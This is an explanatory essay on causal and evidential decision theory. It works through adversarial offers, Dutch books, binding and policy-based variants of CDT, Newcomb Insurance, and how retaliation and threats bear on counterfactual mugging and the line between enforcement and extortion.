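The three credences add up to 1, so the chances of finding money in B1 and in B2 add up to 1 + *p*₀. At least one box therefore has at least an even chance of containing money. Buying that box is worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it.

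The seller, by contrast, expects to profit whichever box he buys, because that box contains money only if her forecast was wrong, which has a 25 per cent chance. She receives $1 and expects to pay out 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so her expected gain is $0.25. An evidential agent would use the same 25 per cent probability, value buying either box at −$0.25, and buy nothing.

Suppose the buyer is initially 60 per cent sure that the seller predicted he would buy B1 and 40 per cent sure that she predicted B2. He values B2 at 0.6 × $3 − $1 = $0.80, so he pays for it. He then realises that she probably predicted this, and that his box has a 75 per cent chance of being empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he knows in advance he will regret his choice.

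The offer also works with a less accurate seller. If her accuracy is ½ + ε, she can replace the $3 with any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55 per cent accuracy, she could use $2.10. The buyer would then expect to gain at least 5 cents, and the seller would expect to gain 5.5 cents. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's moves. Over about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

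### Paying to avoid the offer

A causal theorist may not be impressed by a loss in expectation, since the two sides disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a *Dutch book*, a series of offers that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. To build one, they add an extra offer before the sale of the box. The more obvious extra offer, letting the buyer return the box for a small fee once he regrets buying it, would fail because a causal agent would foresee returning it and so would not buy it.

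On Sunday the seller makes her forecast and fills the boxes. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She makes no forecast about whether he will pay. He knows all the rules, and on Monday he cannot bind himself to any action on Tuesday.

He could keep all his money by paying nothing on Monday and buying neither box on Tuesday. But he knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, even if he can't yet tell which one. Like the borrower with her loan, he can only predict his later choice, and he thinks the seller has probably predicted it too.

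| What happens | Buyer's expected result, as he sees it on Monday |
|---|---|
| He pays to cancel the sale | −$0.20 for certain |
| He doesn't pay, and buys a box on Tuesday | −$0.25 |
| He doesn't pay, and buys nothing on Tuesday | $0, but he knows he won't do this |

So he pays the $0.20. He would pay up to $0.25, or up to $1 if the seller's forecasts were infallible.

The buyer loses money because of his purchase on Tuesday, not because he uses CDT on Monday. Someone who followed EDT on Monday and knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay to cancel. The seller would prefer him not to cancel, because she expects to make $0.25 from the sale and only $0.20 from the cancellation.

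### Nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday

Causal theorists can defend their change of verdict in Newcomb's problem on the grounds that the agent can no longer influence the closed box once the forecast has been made. EDT changes its verdict similarly when the boxes are transparent, because a commitment is no longer evidence about their contents once the agent has seen them.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that no such explanation is available here. The seller made her forecast on Sunday, so the buyer can't affect the contents of the boxes on Monday or Tuesday, and he learns nothing about them between the two days. On Monday he treats his purchase as a sign that the box he buys will be empty, but on Tuesday he ignores this sign. The only change is that the purchase is now a present act instead of a future one.

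This makes the buyer's inconsistency harder to defend than the one in Newcomb's problem. It also costs him money for certain, so he can't use the common defense that nobody can exploit such an inconsistency.

### Which binding acts would help

Suppose that on Monday the buyer can leave a third party a deposit that he forfeits if he buys a box on Tuesday. A box contains at most $3 and costs $1, so he can never expect to gain more than $2 by buying one, and a deposit of $2.01 is enough to stop him. He gets the deposit back on Wednesday. A causal agent would make this deposit, and would pay up to $0.20 to arrange it, because his best alternative is to pay the seller that much to cancel.

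The deposit works because it can bind him only to buying nothing. Suppose instead that on Monday he can bind himself to any plan, including buying a particular box. The seller has already made her forecast, so he calculates as he would on Tuesday. Binding himself to buy one of the boxes looks worth at least $0.50, and binding himself to buy nothing is worth $0, so he binds himself to buying that box. If the seller forecasts bound buyers as accurately as unbound ones, he loses $0.25 on average, which is more than the certain loss of $0.20 he avoided.

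If he were free to choose any plan, he would have to bind himself before Sunday. Binding himself to buy B1 would then cause the seller to leave B1 empty with 75 per cent probability, so he would value this plan at −$0.25 and prefer to buy nothing.

For the same reason, binding himself does not help the buyer in the single-stage offer. He first hears of the offer after the seller has made her forecast, and he has only one choice to make. If he could bind himself when the offer arrived, he would bind himself to buying a box. He could avoid this only if he had bound himself before the forecast, for example by signing a general contract like the one for counterfactual mugging.

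### Punishing a coin toss

A buyer who tossed a coin that the seller couldn't predict would make at least $0.50 on average, because he would avoid whichever box she left empty half the time. But CDT never gives him a reason to prefer the coin. Under CDT, tossing is worth the average of the two boxes, which can't be more than the value of the better one. He might toss if the boxes looked equally good, but he could just as well break the tie alphabetically. The seller might also be able to prevent a tie by always putting an extra cent in B1.

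Some causal agents might still toss a coin whenever they are indifferent. The seller could try leaving both boxes empty whenever she forecasts a toss. This is unreliable, because a buyer who thinks she expects him to toss will also think both boxes are probably empty, and so may buy nothing. She could then raise the prize. If he thought there was an 80 per cent chance that both were empty, he would still give one of the boxes at least a 10 per cent chance of containing money, so a prize of more than $10 would tempt him.

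A simpler method is for the seller to watch the buyer and remove the money from both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. CDT takes this punishment into account, because the toss now causes the boxes to be empty. If she is certain to notice, tossing a coin to choose a box is worth −$1, which is worse than buying nothing, so no causal agent will toss. The buyer is then back in the original problem, where he buys a box without tossing and his expected loss, by the seller's estimate, is $0.25.

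Her threat works even if she doesn't notice every coin toss. Suppose both boxes look worth $0.50 to him and she has a 10 per cent chance of catching him. Tossing is then worth 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.35, which is less than $0.50, so he picks a box without the coin. Her threat is also credible, because emptying the boxes saves her the money inside.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the reply that nobody could observe whether a buyer is choosing at random. They see no reason to think that observing this is less realistic than predicting a choice that isn't random.

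### Versions of CDT that don't buy

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer relies on the credences he had before deliberating. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, prefers a version of CDT under which an option must be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once you expect to choose it. None of the buyer's options is ratifiable. If he expects to buy B1, he should think that B1 is probably empty and that B2 would be better. The reverse holds if he expects to buy B2. If he expects to buy nothing, he should think there is a 75 per cent chance that both boxes are full, so buying either would be worth at least $1.25.

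Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. Something will eventually lead him to act, but he won't have made a rational choice. If the seller can foresee the buyer's indecision but not how it will end, the buyer is in the same position as someone who decides by tossing a coin the seller can't predict. He expects a profit, has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday, and does better than an evidential agent.

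If the seller can also foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer has no stable state to be in. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who held that rationality gives no guidance here. On that view, a buyer who knows that he is inclined to buy a box should pay the $0.20, and Schwarz isn't sure how bad this would be.

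This reply works best for an unpredictable buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that also gives good advice to predictable agents, such as a deterministic program whose source code the seller has read. For such an agent, Schwarz relies on an intuition that buying nothing is better, and it isn't clear how a causal theory would justify that intuition.

The buyer might also be cautious. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that CDT recommends the risky option only to a risk-neutral agent in a closely related case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that includes a safe option. In the adversarial offer, a buyer who gave losses more than twice the weight of gains would turn down an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1. But the seller could put more money in the boxes. She makes a profit with any sum below $4 if her predictions are 75 per cent accurate,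 and with any sum below $100 if they are 99 per cent accurate, so only a very cautious buyer would be safe from an accurate seller.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more reliable repair. The buyer could consider several probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected value under any of them. Under one distribution B1 is probably empty, and under another B2 is, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, because this is worth $1,000 more under every distribution. The drawback is that he turns down both of the seller's boxes while knowing that at least one contains $3. Some philosophers think that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two such complementary bets.

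### Whether being unable to bind oneself is an excuse

Causal theorists could also blame the buyer's situation. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, take this approach to a set of puzzles in which each of infinitely many choices looks beneficial but making them all guarantees a loss. They oppose adding a rule that condemns the whole sequence of choices. They argue that such a rule would not motivate anyone, because people make decisions one at a time, and that an agent whose individual choices are all rational has done nothing wrong.

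Meacham turns their view into what he calls the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

One of their puzzles is Satan's Apple. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, speeding up so that he has offered her every piece within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any one piece doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many, so she is always better off taking it. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

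The Binding Principle would excuse the $0.20 that the buyer pays on Monday, because he would not pay it if he could bind himself. It would not excuse his purchase in the single-stage offer, which he would make even if he could bind himself in any way when the offer arrived. So even if the principle is true, the causal theorist still has to explain the single-stage purchase.

Meacham thinks the principle is false, and compares it with an earlier defence of CDT. In Death in Damascus, a man has to spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death is an excellent predictor and will be waiting in the city where she expects him to go. Whichever city he leans towards, the other looks safer, so under CDT his decision is never stable. Some philosophers replied that the instability would disappear if he could choose with a coin that Death couldn't predict. Meacham objects that a man with such a coin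 faces a different decision, because he has an even chance of surviving, while a man without one will almost certainly die. If a theory gives bad advice for the man without a coin, its advice for the man with one is irrelevant.

He makes the same objection about binding. If Eve would be fine were she able to bind herself, that shows only that she would be fine in a different situation. The ability to bind oneself is useful, but so is omniscience, and nobody would excuse a theory's bad results on the grounds that they happen only to people who don't know everything.

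Meacham does accept the weaker principle that a bad result doesn't count against any particular decision theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't help CDT with the adversarial offers, because an evidential agent refuses both without binding itself. An evidential agent would still eat Satan's apple, but Meacham describes another theory under which Eve may stop.

*Satan's Apple* also bears on whether a guaranteed loss shows irrationality. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a scheme that drains their wealth step by step, although their preferences have no obvious defect. If neither binding nor a better account of deliberation solves her problem, perhaps this vulnerability isn't a sign of irrationality. A causal theorist could say the same about the $0.20. But Eve's problem arises only because she faces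 infinitely many offers, whereas the buyer faces two.

### Policy-CDT and the peppermint

If the buyer has no binding act, he could adopt policy-CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer consider as a repair. On Tuesday he would then follow the policy that he would have committed himself to on Monday. He has four policies to compare: pay to cancel, buy B1, buy B2, or buy nothing. Buying nothing is certain to leave him $0.20 better off than paying to cancel, so he will not pay. (Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, he doesn't need to have made a plan on Monday.)

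Policy-CDT therefore avoids the Dutch book. But it doesn't change what he does in the single-stage offer, which has no earlier decision to refer back to, so he still buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. He may do the same in the two-stage version. Unless he judges the policies from a time before Sunday's forecast, buying one of the boxes looks better on Monday than buying nothing, just as it does when he can freely choose how to bind himself.

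It is hard to say which earlier time policy-CDT should use. Suppose it uses a time just before the agent's first decision in the case. On Thursday the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. Just before Thursday's decision, the agent would want to commit to one-boxing, so policy-CDT recommends one-boxing on Saturday. If the agent is not offered a peppermint, its first decision comes after the scan, and policy-CDT recommends taking both boxes. With a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate, the offer of a peppermint is therefore worth $979,000 to the agent, whether or not it eats the peppermint.

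Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a case in which the buyer's wife deals with the seller on Monday. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. If that theory is CDT, she pays $0.20 to keep her husband from buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear what policy-CDT should recommend here, because no single person makes both decisions.

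Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* avoids the peppermint problem by always starting from the same point. It assigns each comprehensive strategy *s* the value

CoEU(*s*) = Σ ic(*w* : *s*) · iu(*w*)

This is the expected utility formula, with a strategy in place of an act and the agent's initial credences (ic) and utilities (iu) in place of its present ones. Meacham prefers to interpret the initial credences as those the agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all, so they don't depend on whether anyone offers it a peppermint.

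People often ask Meacham why an agent should act on its initial credences instead of its present ones. He replies that this begs the question if it assumes that acting reasonably means maximising expected utility by one's present credences. The strategy can also include responses to what the agent has learned. But he admits that the theory has odd results. It implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober, even though she believes she will probably drink.

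*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* treats policy-CDT as another name for *updateless CDT*, which it defines with a diagram. As in Spohn's diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, but each variable also has a *mechanism*, which determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism behind the agent's act *D* is its decision rule, written *D̃*. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied the agent, so the decision rule influences the prediction as well as the act. The two theories maximise different quantities:

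- CDT: E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), observations]
- Updateless CDT: E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)]

Here "do" means setting a variable from outside and working out the effects. Setting the act to one-boxing leaves the prediction unchanged, but setting the rule to one-boxing changes both the act and the prediction. Updateless CDT therefore recommends one-boxing even if there was no earlier decision.

By the same formula, updateless CDT recommends refusing the single-stage adversarial offer. A rule of buying B1 would cause the seller to leave B1 empty with 75 per cent probability, so that rule is worth −$0.25, while a rule of buying nothing is worth $0. Oesterheld and Conitzer's policy-CDT recommends buying a box here, so the two theories are different. Updateless CDT avoids both losing money to the seller and the peppermint problem, but only by giving up two-boxing, the verdict many causal theorists most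 want to keep. Unlike functional decision theory, it still recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against an agent with identical source code, because one agent's rule doesn't physically cause the other's.

A theory of this kind also has to explain how an agent can now choose a rule that the predictor studied last week. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes a similar policy-based theory and discusses what a policy is and when it exists. Like updateless CDT, Barnett's theory sometimes ignores what the agent has observed, which Barnett argues is an advantage for an agent that needs to give others reliable assurances.

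A general test of whether a theory needs binding acts is to add to a decision problem, for each possible policy, an act that binds the agent to that policy. The theory passes if it still ranks some ordinary act as highly as the best binding act. CDT passes when the outcome depends on the agent's policy only through what the agent actually does. It can fail when someone else responds to a forecast of the policy, as in Newcomb's problem.

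### Newcomb Insurance

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised Newcomb Insurance, another test of whether a causal agent's choices fit together over time. Schwarz analyses it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The open box is empty, and the closed box contains $100 if a very accurate predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before seeing its winnings, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

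| Plan | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, the agent is almost sure that the forecast was right, so it will bet "right" whichever choice it has made. Knowing this, it can consistently take one box and expect $125, or take both and expect $25. But whatever the forecast was, each of these plans does $50 worse than an alternative. Taking one box and betting "right" does worse than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" does worse than taking one and betting "wrong".

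Ahmed uses this against the usual argument for two-boxing, which is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know some particular alternative would have left you better off. He thinks anyone who accepts this principle for single acts should also accept it for sequences of acts, and causal agents violate it for sequences.

Schwarz rejects the step from acts to sequences. An agent deciding about the boxes has no direct control over its later bet and should treat it like another person's act. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring this about alone. Similarly, the agent could make $50 more only by changing both choices, which it can't do at either time.

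This is also the best defence of the buyer's choice on Monday. He can't control then whether he will buy a box on Tuesday, so it makes sense for him to pay $0.20 to avoid buying one. The defence doesn't show that it makes sense to buy the box on Tuesday, when he does have control. Newcomb Insurance is also less damaging to CDT, because an agent that takes one box and bets "right" expects $125, as much as an evidential agent expects.

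Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a version of the case in which being able to bind itself makes a causal agent poorer. The agent can now also choose between one box and both by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee. If it makes its two decisions separately, it can take one box, bet "right" and expect $125. If it can settle both decisions at once, it can't settle on that plan, because as soon as it expects to take one box, taking both and betting "wrong" looks $50 better. The only plan that still looks best once the agent expects to follow it is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. The predictor foresees the plan to toss a coin, so the closed box has only a 50% chance of containing the $100. Schwarz concludes that such an agent should not use a power to bind its later choice.

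Schwarz is more troubled by a case from J. Dmitri Gallow. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent picks A. If the predictor expected it to swap, A contains the bill and B is empty, so swapping costs $60 and keeping A costs $100. If the predictor expected it to keep A, A is empty and B contains $100, so swapping gains $40 and keeping A gains nothing. Swapping is better by $40 either way, so a causal agent always swaps and usually ends up $60 poorer. An evidential agent keeps its box and usually breaks even.

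Before the forecast, a causal agent would pay up to $60 to have the option of swapping removed, if the predictor were certain to be right. After the forecast, it would pay up to $40 to keep that option.

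## A predictor who punishes those who refuse to honour an offer

A causal agent that has signed nothing may still keep its side of a deal if it expects to suffer for refusing. In the counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks for $100 after the coin has landed tails. An agent that first hears of the game then has had no chance to bind itself, so CDT tells it to keep the money. Now suppose the agent also knows that this predictor retaliates against anyone who refuses, and assume for the time being that the retaliation is certain to follow. (Whether a punisher would really go through with it is the problem of the chain store.)

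The predictor could retaliate in three ways:

- **Harm after a refusal.** It waits to see whether the agent pays, and harms the agent if it doesn't.
- **Lost offers.** It waits to see whether the agent pays, and never deals with a refuser again.
- **Harm in advance.** It forecasts that the agent will refuse, and harms the agent before the agent has chosen.

### Harm after a refusal

Suppose refusing costs the agent $150. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent loses $100 by paying and $150 by refusing, so causal and evidential agents both pay. The $150 penalty makes paying the better option, as the $1,000 forfeit does in Nesov's contract.

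To bind itself by contract, the agent would have to sign before the forecast. With retaliation, it only has to know about the threat when it chooses, provided the predictor could foresee that it would know. Secret retaliation helps nobody, because an agent unaware of it would lose $150 by refusing on tails and win nothing on heads, for an average loss of $75. An agent that has heard a rumour of retaliation pays if it thinks the rumour is more than two-thirds likely to be true, because the expected harm is then above $100.

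The predictor also has to see who refused. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) notes that when people can't observe compliance, they may have to attach the penalty to something they can observe, for example by punishing all employees for the misconduct of one. Suppose twenty agents each owe the predictor $100, and it can see only whether the full $2,000 has arrived. If it hasn't, each of them loses $150. An agent that expects the other nineteen to pay will also pay, since refusing would trigger the penalty. But an agent that expects even one other to refuse expects to lose the $150 whatever it does, and paying would raise its loss to $250. So either everyone pays or nobody does, depending on what they expect of each other.

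### Lost offers

According to Schelling, many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy the trust needed for later agreements, which are worth more than the gain from cheating once.

Suppose that a mechanic repairs a farmer's pump every spring and sends his bill afterwards. Each repair is worth *v* to her and the bill is *c*. She counts anything that happens a year from now at a fraction *d* of its present value. The mechanic goes only by her record, and if she ever refuses to pay he will never work for her again. Once he has done this year's repair, refusing saves her *c*. Paying preserves a gain of *v* − *c* in every later year, so she pays when

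*c* ≤ *d*(*v* − *c*) + *d*²(*v* − *c*) + *d*³(*v* − *c*) + …

The right-hand side adds up to *d*(*v* − *c*)/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives *c* − *dc* ≤ *dv* − *dc*, which simplifies to

*c* ≤ *dv*

The condition is the same if she plans to cheat him next year. In that case, paying today buys her exactly one more repair, which is worth *dv* to her now.

If a repair is worth $500 and the bill is $300, she pays as long as *d* is at least 0.6. The fraction has to allow for the chance that there will be no next year. Suppose a year's delay takes 10 per cent off the value of anything, and there is a 30 per cent chance each year that she will sell the farm. Then *d* is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, next year's repair is worth $315 to her today, and she pays. If the chance of selling were 35 per cent, it would be worth only $292.50, and she would refuse. (If she knew which repair would be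 the last, backward induction would undo the whole arrangement, as it did with repeated muggings.)

Biologists use a similar model to explain cooperation. In the repeated donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes as the most basic model of reciprocity, two players decide in each round whether to give up *c* so that the other gains *b*. Suppose each cooperates until the other fails to, and then stops for good. Defecting gets a player *b* once and nothing afterwards, while cooperating is worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is therefore at least as good when *c* ≤ *db*, which is also the farmer's condition. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) points out that this kind of enforcement requires players to remember past encounters, which people find hard to do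 accurately over long periods.

If *d* is 0.8, the mechanic only has to stay away for three years to make the farmer pay the $300. Losing him for one year costs her $160 in today's terms, two years $288, and three years about $390.

His threat is much weaker if she can go elsewhere. Suppose another mechanic does the same repair for $330, paid in advance. Losing the first mechanic then costs her only $30 a year, or $120 in all at the same *d*, so she keeps the $300. To deter her, he needs the other mechanics to refuse her as well.

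The threat to refuse future service may also fail because the cheat no longer needs the service. The borrower with the unsecured loan ends the year holding $1,500. If she keeps it all, she can buy next year's stock with her own money and make $500 a year, $100 more than by borrowing and repaying. She then loses nothing if the lender never lends to her again. He can deter her only if she spends her earnings every year and needs a new loan each time. In that case *v* is $1,500 and *c* is $1,100, so she repays if *d* is at least about 0.73.

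Parties with only one deal to make can sometimes split it into instalments. Schelling imagines two donors who each agree to send $1,000,000 to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks the full million. If they take turns giving $10,000, neither ever has more than $10,000 at risk, and each can stop as soon as the other does. Strict causal agents who cared only about the money would still have no reason to pay the last instalment, which would remove their reason to pay the earlier ones.

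### Harm in advance

Now suppose the predictor makes its forecast on Monday. If it expects the agent to refuse, it takes $150 from the agent's account that evening. It tosses the coin on Tuesday. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100 on Wednesday. The agent hasn't looked at its balance.

| | The predictor expected payment | The predictor expected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | −$100 | −$250 |
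| The agent refuses | $0 | −$150 |

Paying makes the agent $100 poorer in both columns, so a causal agent refuses. If the predictor is infallible, an agent who refuses has already lost the $150. The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with a fine instead of a prize, so if causal theorists are right that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for being irrational, this one fines them for being rational.

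An evidential agent that hasn't checked its account expects to lose $100 by paying and $150 by refusing, so it pays. If the predictor could be wrong, the agent would pay only if the predictor were more than 83 per cent accurate. If the agent had checked its account, it would learn nothing new from paying and would refuse.

A causal agent does have a reason to bind itself before Monday, because unbound it will lose $150 and win nothing. A contract would save it the $150 and give it the usual expected gain of $4,950 from the game, so it would pay up to $5,100 for one. The harm in advance makes the contract more valuable but can't replace it. With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, the contract would still be worth $4,070. After Monday's forecast, signing would only give the agent an even chance of having to hand over $100.

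A small change gives a causal agent a reason to pay at the time of choice. Suppose the predictor takes $150 from everyone on Monday and later returns it to all except those who refuse to pay. On Wednesday, paying costs $100 and gets the agent $150 back, so a causal agent pays. The money leaves the account on the same day as before, but now paying affects whether the agent gets it back. The $150 serves as a deposit, and Schelling mentions that people once exchanged hostages for this purpose.

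Computer programs can combine binding with retaliation. DiGiovanni discusses a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other before acting. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, mutual defection 1, and cooperating with a defector 0. A player who knows that the other has submitted this program gets 3 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so a causal agent submits the copy. Like the predictor on Monday, the program punishes a defection before it happens. But the players choose their programs before the programs read each other, so each player's choice can still affect what the other program does.

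### How the threatened agent gains

Before the coin toss, the agent should want the predictor to threaten retaliation, even though it would be glad to see the threat disappear once the predictor asks for the $100. If the agent knows that the predictor will not retaliate, the predictor forecasts a refusal and pays nothing on heads. If the agent knows that a refusal will cost it $150, the predictor forecasts payment, and the agent expects $4,950 from the game without ever suffering the harm. A causal agent that heard of the game in time would pay up to $4,950 for the predictor to start punishing refusals.

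The size of the harm limits which services a provider can profitably offer on credit. Suppose a service costs him *k* and is worth *v* to a customer, and he can inflict a harm *H* on her if she doesn't pay. He needs a price above *k*. She will agree only to a price below *v*, and afterwards she will pay only if the price is below *H*. They can find a suitable price only if *k* is below both *v* and *H*, so he will provide nothing on credit when *H* is zero.

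The hitchhiker's ride costs the driver $200 and saves her from a loss of $1,000,000. If he could do her only $150 worth of harm in town, he would leave her in the desert. If he could do her $250 worth, he could safely drive her for any price between $200 and $250. More power to harm her would only let him charge more, as would courts that enforced a fare of any size. She is therefore best off with a driver who can do just enough harm to make her pay his $200 costs.

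DiGiovanni argues that selection favours agents whom others treat well after observing them. Among known retaliators, a causal agent will be treated well without any change to its decision theory. The driver can see that the hitchhiker will pay him, because she knows he would retaliate if she didn't.

### Whether retaliation only changes the payoffs

One objection is that none of this solves the counterfactual mugging. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that the agent's decision changes nothing else, which rules out harm for refusing, and that the agent will never meet the predictor again, which rules out losing future offers. An agent that stands to lose $150 by refusing has a different and much easier problem.

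For the purpose of judging CDT, the objection is correct. If someone thinks a rational agent would pay in Nesov's version, the fact that a causal agent pays in another version gives them no reason to change their mind. Meacham made the same complaint about defending a theory by giving its followers a coin to toss or a way to bind themselves.

But a contract also works by changing the payoffs. Anything that gets a causal agent to pay has to do this, because such an agent pays only when paying has better effects. A causal agent can therefore get the benefits of keeping promises if someone changes the payoffs, and the remaining question is how often someone will. Suppose that 40 per cent of the predictors an agent meets retaliate against refusals, and that the agent can tell which ones do. A causal agent with no access to contracts will average $1,980 per game. An agent that pays every predictor,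 as functional decision theory recommends, will average $4,950, so following CDT still costs $2,970 per game.

The prospect of losing offers may also partly explain the intuition that one ought to pay. LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* reports Yudkowsky's view that most people say they would pay when they imagine the predictor as a regular part of the world that often asks such questions.

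### Enforcement and extortion

The $150 threat would work equally well on someone the predictor had offered nothing. A robber who demands $100 and threatens $150 worth of damage gives his victim the same choice between losing $100 and losing $150, and a causal agent hands over the money. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) uses one game for both blackmail and deterrence, in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the victim's choice or punish it. The game's payoffs don't show whether the victim owed anything, so the difference between enforcing a deal and extorting money must lie in what happened earlier.

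An Alignment Forum post, *extortion and trade negotiations*, tries to define extortion relative to a *default*, which is what would have happened without the threat. The victim must be worse off than in the default whether they give in or suffer the threatened harm. The threatener must do best if the victim gives in, and must do worse by carrying out the threat than by backing down or never making it. The robber meets all these conditions if doing the damage would leave him worse off.

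Suppose a driver has brought the hitchhiker to town for a promised $1,000 and will do $1,500 worth of damage if she doesn't pay. If the default is that she dies in the desert, he is not an extortionist, because she is far better off even after he punishes her. If the default is that she is safe in town with her money, he is an extortionist, because paying and being punished both leave her worse off. The post acknowledges that people often disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey.

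One way to set the default is to ask whether the agent would have accepted the whole arrangement beforehand, including the threat. The hitchhiker would have accepted, because the arrangement leaves her $999,000 better off. So would the agent in the counterfactual mugging, which would have expected to gain $4,950. The robber's victim would have refused, since the arrangement only costs him $100.

This criterion depends on which time counts as "beforehand". Suppose the driver had secretly damaged the hitchhiker's car that morning. She would still accept his terms in the desert, but before he damaged the car she would have wanted no dealings with him. The comparison therefore has to be with a world in which he never interfered, not with her situation when he makes his offer.

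It also lets people force their services on others. Suppose the mechanic repairs the pump while the farmer is away, then demands $300 and threatens to do $450 worth of damage if she refuses. She would have accepted this beforehand if the only alternative was a broken pump, because the repair is worth $500 to her. But he could have demanded $490 on the same grounds, and she has lost the chance to bargain, call someone cheaper or mend the pump herself.

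Requiring the agent's actual consent resolves the mechanic case, because the farmer, unlike the hitchhiker, never agreed to pay. But Nesov's agent didn't agree to anything either, since it first heard of the game after the coin had landed. If consent is required, a predictor that threatens this agent with a $150 penalty is extorting $100 from it, even though the agent would gladly have taken the bet.

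Consent is not enough, because a robber can get his victim to sign a promise at gunpoint. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a test for when a threat used to obtain an agreement is unlawfully coercive, even if the threatened action is lawful. The threat must be *contrived*, meaning that the threatened action would not have happened if making the threat had been impossible. For example, a driver might say he will drive on unless the hitchhiker agrees to pay. Whether his threat is contrived depends on what he would have done if bargaining had been impossible, which perhaps only he knows. If he would have driven on because he wouldn't spend $200 on a stranger for nothing, he is only warning her. If he would have taken her for free, his threat is contrived and her agreement shouldn't count.

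| Case | Gain from the whole arrangement, judged beforehand | Did the agent consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker who promised an honest driver $1,000 | +$999,000 | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging, first heard of after tails | +$4,950 | No |
| Pump repaired without asking, bill of $300 | +$200 | No |
| Robber who demands $100 | −$100 | No |
| Promise of $100 signed at gunpoint | −$100 | Only under a contrived threat |

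The honest driver satisfies both criteria and the robber satisfies neither. The mugging and the unrequested repair get the same result on each criterion, although many people would feel differently about them. One possible reason is that the mechanic could have asked first, whereas the predictor could not if the agent was out of reach until after the toss. A predictor that could have explained the game in advance but chose not to would seem much more like the mechanic.

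Philosophers have run into the same difficulty over baselines. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* explains that since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay, most have analysed coercion by how a demand changes the victim's situation. Nozick considered two baselines, the normal course of events and the course that morality requires. If the hitchhiker normally cheats people, the driver's threat leaves her worse off than the normal course of events. But morality presumably requires her to pay, and by that standard she loses nothing by complying. The moral baseline gives the answer most people want, but only because it assumes that she owes the money, and the main reason to think so is that she agreed to pay.

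Threatening to withdraw future offers can also be a means of extortion. If *d* is 0.8, the mechanic's future visits are worth $800 to the farmer. Each spring's bill is a fair price for a repair, but he could threaten to stop coming unless she pays him $700 for nothing. Schelling gives an abstract example in which a player has no threat worth making in either of two games when they are played separately. When both are decided at once, one player can threaten to spoil the second game, where their interests coincide, unless the other gives way in the first. Schelling suggests that a player at risk should hand each game to a different agent, paid only according to the result of that game.

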